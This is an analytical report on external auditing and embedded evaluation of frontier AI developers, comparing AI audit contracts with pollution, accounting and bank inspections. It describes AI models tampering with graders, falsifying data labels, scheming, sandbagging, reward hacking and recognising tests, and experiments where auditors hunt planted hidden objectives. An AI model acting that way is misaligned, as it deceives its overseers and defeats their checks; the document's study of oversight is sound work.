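Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one AI system. An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. Auditors at the upper levels take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception large enough to matter.

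In the hypothetical case of the model that tampered with its grader, an AAL-1 auditor might test the released model and read management's memo about "some grading issues". An AAL-2 auditor would have a fair chance of getting the incident log. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to establish that the log was complete and unedited, and that no second log existed.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and asks companies and funders to pay for research and trials. At AAL-4, for example, an auditor would need to confirm that the company has disclosed every training run and that the weights being tested are the ones staff use. Auditors have no way to do this that is as reliable as a bank examiner's check of a list of loans against the ledger.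 There are also too few auditors for such work.

Spending longer at the company would not solve this by itself. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes its models and the software around them. They suggest periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after a release or a serious incident and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Each conclusion would come with a list of its assumptions and expire when any of them stopped being true.

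Several people who wrote the paper work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour. All three organisations would gain from more auditing, but the paper places the best current work, including theirs, at the lowest level.

### From testing models to working inside

Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could read its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41–51% of samples, so the drop may not reflect how it behaves in real use. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

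Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final checkpoint, however long, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the company, with access equivalent to an employee's.

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of such an arrangement into seven questions, about scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. They would start with three subjects: how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. All three concern use inside the company, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, which is how often American banks file their call reports.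 They also argue that having evaluators work inside the company can be safer for the developer than giving them remote access, because it allows stronger security controls.

An evaluator with a desk and a password still has to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

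1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not find a tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about it, the developer would notice.

An evaluator could check the first claim by examining what Apollo Research calls a training run's dynamics: checkpoints from the middle of the run, transcripts of what the model did, the rewards it received, and how staff responded to warning signs. The hypothetical incident log would be central evidence.

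The third claim is much easier to disprove than to confirm, because a single attempt disproves it. Suppose the company's agents have done a million tasks, and an evaluator reads 3,000 of them at random and finds no attempt. If one task in 1,000 had involved an attempt, a sample of that size would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. So the evaluator could not confidently rule out nearly 1,000 attempts across the million tasks. To support the word "never", the evaluator would need the complete logs and an automated way to search them.

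Having evaluators test specific claims partly answers Cotra's complaint that companies seldom say anything precise enough to check. OpenAI adopted similar language in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants each safety claim to name the risks and conditions it covers, along with its assumptions and limits. But whoever writes the claims also decides what the evaluator checks, so a developer could write five narrow claims, pass all five and never mention the grader. Apollo's design guards against this by fixing the four claims in advance for every developer.

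More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated September 18. It has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. They keep editorial control, no frontier developer owns or governs them, they do no other significant business with one, and their pay never depends on their findings.
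2. Each developer hosts several evaluators with different expertise, who may say publicly where they disagree.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the board, and the company can redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security or individual privacy.
4. The company may not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on funding even after publishing them.
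5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, but not customers' sensitive data.

The fourth condition is probably the hardest to write into a contract. A company can promise not to sue its critics, but a promise to keep paying them offers little protection once the contract is up for renewal.

### The September pledges

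By the time of the letter, the heads of several developers had endorsed the idea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for embedded evaluators as a first step towards pacing AI development. The letter also links to supportive posts by Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. On September 12, Altman pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", a phrase that people later quoted back at him.

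Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to giving an outside evaluator information rights, though Anthropic kept the right to redact METR's evidence. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, while Anthropic pays its other embedded evaluator, Accenture.

OpenAI started from much tighter terms. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The contract terms were confidential, as were the outputs of any unreleased model or model snapshot. One excerpt let the duty of confidentiality expire after two years, except for trade secrets. A tester who found tampering in an intermediate checkpoint might therefore have had to keep quiet for two years, or indefinitely if OpenAI considered the finding a trade secret.

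In practice, OpenAI approved some publications, including reports by METR and Apollo. It said it reviewed them for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But readers of an approved report could not know what the tester had wanted to add.

### OpenAI's pilot, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names four evaluators with different agreements: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

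**Scope.** According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI on questions that match its four claims. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting faults in the grading to earn a high score). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for the other two evaluators, METR and Goodfire. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers or actions. It also has a preliminary agreement to retest the company's monitoring system. Goodfire will analyse models' internals to help debug training, mainly for OpenAI's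 own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which would make Goodfire closer to a consultant than to an overseer.

**Models and records.** Transluce gets a handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their raw chains of thought. It also gets selected internal tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce may ask for more than its contract lists, but OpenAI can refuse, so Transluce has no information right to anything beyond the list. METR may sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the largest run, and sets its own priorities within it. This avoids much of the problem in Milgrom's model, where the seller picks the evidence. Limiting METR to the largest run does not obviously favour OpenAI.

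**Conversations with staff.** Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Suppose the engineer who repaired the hypothetical grader is not on the approved list. She cannot share her worry with an evaluator without her employer finding out, and California's law does not clearly protect her for sharing it, so she might sensibly decide to say nothing.

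**Attestation.** Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake, and it can also improve the evidence, because an informal remark becomes a statement that the company stands behind. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers then can't tell whether the statement was false, commercially secret or merely embarrassing, which is the difficulty Dye described.

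**Payment and vetting.** Transluce takes no money for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks clients for a fair market fee, which never depends on the outcome, and refuses other grants or investments from them. Both policies satisfy the forum's ban on contingent pay, but neither removes the pressure on an evaluator that wants the company to invite it back. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company could misuse the conflict-of-interest check to keep out a well-known critic, so it would help if evaluators could publish how many people a developer had rejected.

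**Redaction.** OpenAI receives Transluce's report before publication and may request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so these grounds for removal are far broader than the forum's list of critical interests. Apollo's terms are better in that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both evaluators can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions.

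**Internal models.** Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if it finds that one of them tampers with graders. This is the most damaging restriction for the public, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly.

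**Disclosure of refusals.** Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work. This is a large improvement on the 2025 excerpts, under which even the contract terms were secret. Publishing refusals gives OpenAI a reason to grant requests that the contract lets it refuse.

### The dispute over access

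Transluce said from the start that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, was harsher, telling NPR that the four evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

The missing messages matter because people often tell colleagues things they would leave out of a report. An incident log might record only that staff had repaired the grader, while the engineers' messages showed that two of them doubted the repair. But a company's Slack also contains personnel disputes, customers' problems and acquisition plans. The right to read and search the channels where staff discuss training and safety would give evaluators most of what they need.

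OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said these assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with acting voluntarily and choosing credible partners, but says the pilot does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

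The argument sharpened in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale said that such limited access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. OpenAI called Meinke's account a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

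The public statements do not settle who is right. OpenAI had announced that the first stage would include "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", which sounds broader than what Meinke describes, but "selected" let the company choose which ones. If Meinke is right, Apollo could test at most part of its first claim, about what training rewarded. Records from one part of one model's training would not show what models did during internal use.

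The episode does show that an evaluator's right to describe its own working conditions is of some use. Apollo complained within three weeks of the pilot's announcement, while OpenAI still had months to widen the access. Under a contract with secret terms, outsiders might have learned of the problem only from an inconclusive report in the spring, or not at all.

### Why developers limit access, and what might help

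Developers have three serious reasons to limit evaluators' access: trade secrets, security and customers' privacy. Trade secrets are hard to protect because the best evaluators work for several rivals. METR and Apollo have each tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and an evaluator who learns how one company trains its models still knows it when working with the other. OpenAI's protocol for the pilot covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

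Security is a good reason to control how evaluators handle material, but a weaker reason to withhold it, since they can run their tests on the company's own machines, as Transluce will. Constantin reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix faults before an evaluator publishes them, which is reasonable if the contract sets a deadline. Without a deadline, a company could delay a report by fixing the faults slowly.

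Customers never agreed to let an outsider read their files, and even the AI Evaluator Forum exempts their sensitive data. But this data may be mixed with evidence about how a model behaves. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. This could work well, but if the company controls the system, the summary is little more trustworthy than a memo from management. If the model under examination writes the summary, it may have an incentive to leave something out. An evaluator should therefore choose the summarising model and compare a random sample of its summaries with the originals, perhaps with customers' names removed.

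Evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as which tests they use. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that each side needs protection from the other, and explores providing it through cryptography and special hardware. For example, a sealed processor could run the evaluator's tests on the developer's model and release only the agreed results, so neither side would see the other's material. A simpler remedy is to bar the developer from logging the tests, as the European Commission can. Transluce will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, so it has to rely more on OpenAI choosing not to look at its material.

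Cryptography could also make records harder to alter undetected. A developer could compute a short digital fingerprint of its incident log every night and deposit it with an outsider. If someone later edited or deleted an entry, the log would no longer match its fingerprint. The outsider still could not tell whether the engineers had written everything down in the first place.

### When the contract ends

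Transluce's access will end around the middle of January 2027, so it will not cover a training run that starts in February, even if December's results are worrying. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not agreed the details. OpenAI could keep Transluce out without breaking any promise by declining to sign another agreement.

Even while a contract lasts, it is a weak way to compel access. If a developer withheld a log it had promised to share, the evaluator could sue. But courts usually award money for a broken contract, and an unpaid evaluator would struggle to show that it had lost any. The main penalty is bad publicity, which deters a developer only as long as it cares about its reputation for openness. Bank examiners, by contrast, return the following year even if the bank disliked their last report.

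Better contracts could narrow the gap by running for several years, requiring the developer to give six months' notice before ending access, and allowing the evaluator to publish the reason. But only a law could stop the developer from letting the arrangement lapse.

| Question | OpenAI's testing contracts, 2025 | OpenAI's pilot, 2026 | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the evaluator see? | Models intended for release, and more where OpenAI thinks it necessary | Selected models, checkpoints and records on an agreed subject | Whatever senior staff doing similar work can see, except customers' sensitive data |
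| From the source or in summary? | Model outputs directly, with selected internal results | Mostly the source, but Apollo needs confirmation to publish what staff say | The source, with private staff interviews |
| Who selects it? | OpenAI | OpenAI sets the limits; METR samples within one run | The evaluator |
| When? | Usually before a release | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | No fixed period |
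| What follows a refusal or a false answer? | The evaluator can decline to give an assessment | Transluce can appeal to the board's committee and publish the refusal | The evaluator can tell the board and the public |
| To whom may the evaluator pass it on? | The public, with OpenAI's written approval | The public, after redaction; from Transluce, the full findings to the board's committee | The board and the public, with narrow and temporary redactions |

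## Experiments on auditors and their access

The case for giving evaluators more access rests on two assumptions: that people who see more will find more, and that they will report what they find. Researchers have tested the first by planting faults in AI models and asking people or AI agents to find them, and the second on pollution auditors in India.

### Auditors who depend on the plants they audit

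Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Around 2010 plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but measuring everything properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping measurements, even though an auditor can lose its certification for filing a false report.

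Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment on 473 small and medium-sized plants. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a package of four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor found.
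3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' figures with independent ones for both groups of plants.

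Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%.

More access cannot explain this improvement, because auditors in both groups could enter the plants and take the same samples. Better auditors cannot explain it either, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they too reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them.

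Six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, probably because an honest report was most likely to bring them a severe penalty. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% when it was under 1.5 times the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because a few extreme readings influence it. It fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

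The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after the colleges unexpectedly re-measured one of their plants. The researchers think the changes reinforce one another. For example, central payment would achieve little if plants could still pick a lenient auditor, and random assignment would achieve little if auditors could take a bribe without anyone checking their figures.

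A 20% back-check rate is also a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If an auditor falsified one reading at each of 15 plants, the colleges would have a more than 96% chance of retaking at least one of those readings.

These results suggest that a fixed fee is not enough to keep AI evaluators independent as long as developers choose them and nobody routinely repeats the evaluators' work.

### Why more inspections changed little

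The same researchers also tested whether more frequent visits by Gujarat's own inspectors would improve compliance. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at 480 randomly chosen plants and compared them with 480 others. The extra visits improved compliance only slightly.

According to the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), the officials who decided on punishments did not know which group a report came from, and they treated similar findings similarly. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that officials ignored the extra reports.

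A better explanation is that the inspectors already had some idea which plants to visit. When they chose for themselves, they visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra random visits found fewer extreme violators. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment's data, so it is less certain than a direct comparison. They also found that the regulator still knew too little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

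A visit also achieves little unless the regulator follows up. The supplement traces one plant that inspectors visited in September 2008. The regulator ordered it to close four months later, and the plant responded by installing equipment. Inspectors returned twice within a week and apparently found the repair inadequate. After a second closure order in May, the plant changed its production process, and the regulator let it reopen in June.

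Random checks worked well on auditors because an auditor who cannot predict which readings someone will repeat has to be careful with all of them. An inspector looking for the worst polluter does better to follow a good lead, so random checks worked poorly there. An overseer of an AI developer needs to be able to use both random checks and leads, as bank examiners do when they choose loan files. But a new AI regulator would have far fewer leads than Gujarat's inspectors, who had years of experience with their plants, so it would probably have to rely more on random checks at first.

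### The search for a hidden objective

Most audits of advanced AI models in 2024 relied on black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argued that white-box access would let auditors attack a model more effectively, interpret its internal workings more thoroughly and fine-tune it (train it a little further). They also argued for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

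*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which lets them query any kind of model, as often as they like, and see how the system really behaves. The last advantage has weakened since then because models can now often recognise when they are being tested. The two papers do not really conflict, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

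In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how much auditors' access matters. They trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. They then trained it not to reveal this. Four teams that did not know the objective tried to identify it. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026). The fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

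*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data. This makes sense because a model can be trained not to reveal its objective, but that training does not erase the data that taught it the objective.

Four teams are too few to prove much, though. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with only query access. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from its failure which mattered more. All four teams also examined the same model, whose objective might have been unusually easy to find in the data.

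### When looking inside did not help

A competition between human teams is hard to repeat, because the participants cannot forget the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could run the same search many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests, in copies of an open-weight model. They taught each behaviour with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and used two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

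The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after every investigation and succeeded if any was right. This scoring would greatly overstate the usefulness of a real auditor who gave a board ten possible faults, nine of them wrong.

| What the agent could use | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
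| Chat, plus many prompts that made the model continue a raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that supplied the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from a standard set of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

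The three best tools were all black-box. They worked well because a second AI model wrote varied prompts for the agent. When the agent wrote its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. But they made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. The honesty tool hurt performance the most because it often produced false confessions, which the agent then wasted time on.

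In other cases the agent had good evidence but failed to interpret it. One model's planted fault was to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. A tool revealed internal features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent did not make the connection and asked general questions about puzzles and code.

Investigations using ordinary chat found the behaviour only about a third of the time, so these results do not show that a public chat window is enough. The best tools need control over the raw text sent to the model, which a chat window does not offer, so an evaluator's contract should specify this control. *AuditBench* did not test access to training data, which had mattered most to Marks's teams. Haiku 4.5 is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a more capable agent might make better use of the white-box tools.

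The UK AI Security Institute tested human auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A team of three or four researchers examined five models. Two had learned to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, and the other three were honest but had odd habits meant to confuse the team. The team had 160 person-hours and could question the models and inspect their internal activity, but not train them. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly classified all three honest models as sandbaggers.

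The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct test answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance. The team found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, because training also improved some honest models. Guessing by coin toss would get two or three right on average. Five models are too few to estimate the team's usual accuracy well, but the result shows that an auditor with white-box access can be confidently wrong.

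False alarms were also a problem in a study of much simpler models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. Using only queries, it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. But it also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that a program could check were wrong. Most of these described something real but too small to count, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that was not in the model at all.

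Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of two neural networks, but this barely improved its descriptions of them. Neither network had a planted flaw, so the experiment did not test whether weights help to find flaws. Their models had only 25 inputs each and could not recognise a test, which makes them far easier to audit through queries than a language model.

Other evidence favours white-box access. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that often found substantial bias in language models' predictions where a standard black-box test found little. A different black-box test then confirmed the bias. Queries could therefore reveal it, but the auditors might not have known which queries to try without first looking inside the model.

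The experiments therefore give mixed support to Casper and colleagues' argument. Fine-tuning exposed underperformance that questioning the model had missed. Inspecting a model's internal workings sometimes helped auditors and sometimes misled them. Access to training data may be the most valuable kind, but the evidence for that comes mainly from one contest between four teams. Casper and colleagues' broader claim, that auditors also need documentation and the results of internal tests, remains largely untested.

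### From factories and planted faults to an AI company

The Gujarat audit experiment varied the auditors' incentives while leaving their access unchanged. The searches for planted faults mostly varied access, and the searchers had good reason to report what they found. A real evaluator of an AI developer may have both limited access and a reason to be lenient, and none of these experiments tested that combination.

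Pollution is also much easier to measure than a model's intentions. A college could repeat an auditor's reading with the same equipment and compare the result with the legal limit. Cotra's objection that there is no settled method for measuring intentions applies to back-checks too. Back-checks would work better for narrower claims, such as how often a model tampered with its grader in a given set of transcripts.

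The incentives also differ, because Gujarat had dozens of audit firms competing on price, while frontier AI has a handful of well-known evaluators with reputations to lose. METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, so it has less reason to please a developer than Gujarat's auditors had to please the plants they audited, though it still depends on the developer for access. Duflo and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough, because American financial reporting has had serious failures even where a few large firms dominate the market.

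Planted faults could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave clearer traces inside it than a fault that develops gradually would. But the researchers also trained their models to resist detection, which a developer would normally have no reason to do. The searchers also knew that something was hidden, whereas an evaluator on a routine visit doesn't know whether there is anything to find and may stop too early.

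The largest gap in the AI experiments is that people or agents examined a model, and sometimes its training data, but never a company. Nobody had to ask for an incident log, notice that pages were missing or persuade a reluctant engineer to talk. A developer could test those skills by letting an outsider plant a harmless false incident in the records of one training run. Several evaluators with different levels of access could then look for it without knowing which run to check. If only those who could search staff messages found it, that would be better evidence for such access than any current experiment provides.

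## Statistical studies of inspectors and directors

Bank examiners, audit inspectors and directors routinely have to get information from reluctant companies, and economists have measured the results. Economists can seldom assign inspectors at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did, so they look for an event, such as an office move, that changed oversight for reasons unrelated to the companies' condition. They then check whether the affected companies changed more than similar unaffected ones.

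The method is only as reliable as its comparison group. Such an event also tends to change both how much the overseer can see and how much the company has to fear from the overseer. If both matter, a law that gives overseers of AI developers access without adding penalties will achieve less than these studies suggest.

### Auditors that American inspectors could not visit

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron fraud, inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers for a few clients and judge whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. The law also covers foreign audit firms, but some governments refused to let the inspectors in. As a result, two foreign companies listed on the same New York exchange could have auditors with the same legal duties, even though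 only one of those auditors faced inspection.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors that it could not. Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a client may soon fail. They also reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups showed no observable difference before the inspections began. The gap later appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one.

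Governments decided whether to grant access, though, and those that refused may have differed from the others in ways that also affected audits. An increase in warnings also doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, because a nervous auditor might warn about healthy companies.

Lamoreaux compared auditors that inspectors could visit with auditors they could not, so the threat of a visit could explain the whole result. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, come closer to separating the effect of a visit from that of the threat. They studied companies from 55 countries that had no US listing but used an auditor registered with the PCAOB. An auditor's first inspection improved its work for these clients "over and above the threat" of inspection. PCAOB inspectors review audits of companies listed in the US, so these auditors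 had little reason to fear that anyone would inspect their files on these clients. More likely, the visit changed how the firm worked in general.

Other studies support this. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors respond more strongly to a company's earnings news once public oversight of its auditor begins. This is evidence that investors trust the figures more, though the figures may not be more accurate. *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?* cites two later papers that found greater investor confidence where the PCAOB could inspect foreign auditors.

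### How the PCAOB got into China

The PCAOB's longest dispute over access was with China. In December 2021 it determined that it could not completely inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong "because of positions taken by PRC authorities" (PCAOB, 2021), although American law had given it the right to inspect them nearly two decades earlier.

A year before that determination, Congress had passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required a company's shares to leave American markets if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Hundreds of Chinese companies were at risk of removal, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. The American and Chinese governments reached an agreement in 2022, and that December the PCAOB (2022) announced that it had obtained complete access for the first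 time.

The PCAOB had much better terms than most AI evaluators get. TMTPost, a Chinese business outlet, reports that it chose which two firms to inspect, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government. PCAOB staff could read complete working papers, keep what they needed, and take testimony from anyone who had worked on the audits they picked.

The PCAOB published its first inspection reports on the two firms in May 2023. In seven of the eight audits inspectors reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors tend to choose risky audits, so this share may not hold for Chinese audits in general. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. In 2025 it revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm over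 its work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

There is little doubt that pressure from Congress secured the access. The PCAOB's chair at the time said that access "was only possible because of the leverage" that Congress had created. Congress had no direct power over the Chinese authorities who were refusing, so it threatened companies with the loss of American investors. An AI regulator could need similar leverage if a developer trained its models in a country that forbids foreign inspections.

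Access won in this way also has to be maintained. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman watched inspections in Shanghai. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes this as the first visit to mainland China by a head of the organisation since the agreement took effect. By then Washington was scrutinising the agreement again, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

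### Surprise visits to banks

Italian banks must report their balance sheets and lending to the Bank of Italy every month. Its inspectors also visit some banks unannounced to check whether the reports are true. Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, studied these visits at small mutual banks. Each year the Bank of Italy lists the eligible banks, and a computer program picks which ones to inspect by a rule that seems unrelated to their finances. The researchers could therefore compare inspected banks with others that might just as easily have been inspected.

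In the first quarter after an inspection, a bank's reported bad loans rose by about 3.6% and the money it set aside for losses by 3.8%. The banks had been overstating the quality of these loans in their monthly reports, so the increase roughly shows how much a supervisor who read only the reports would have missed.

Total lending by inspected banks fell by 2.3% and took seven quarters to recover. These banks cut credit to failing firms by about 66% relative to uninspected banks, and moved lending to healthier firms. The 66% partly reflects how failure was defined. A firm counted as failing if an inspected bank reclassified its loan soon after the inspection, and a bank would lend less to a firm whose loan it had just marked as bad. The researchers also checked their results with other measures of a firm's health.

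The main doubt is whether the selection was as good as random. The program that picked the banks is unpublished, and the researchers had its ranking only for those banks. Reassuringly, they found no significant differences between the inspected banks and the other eligible ones.

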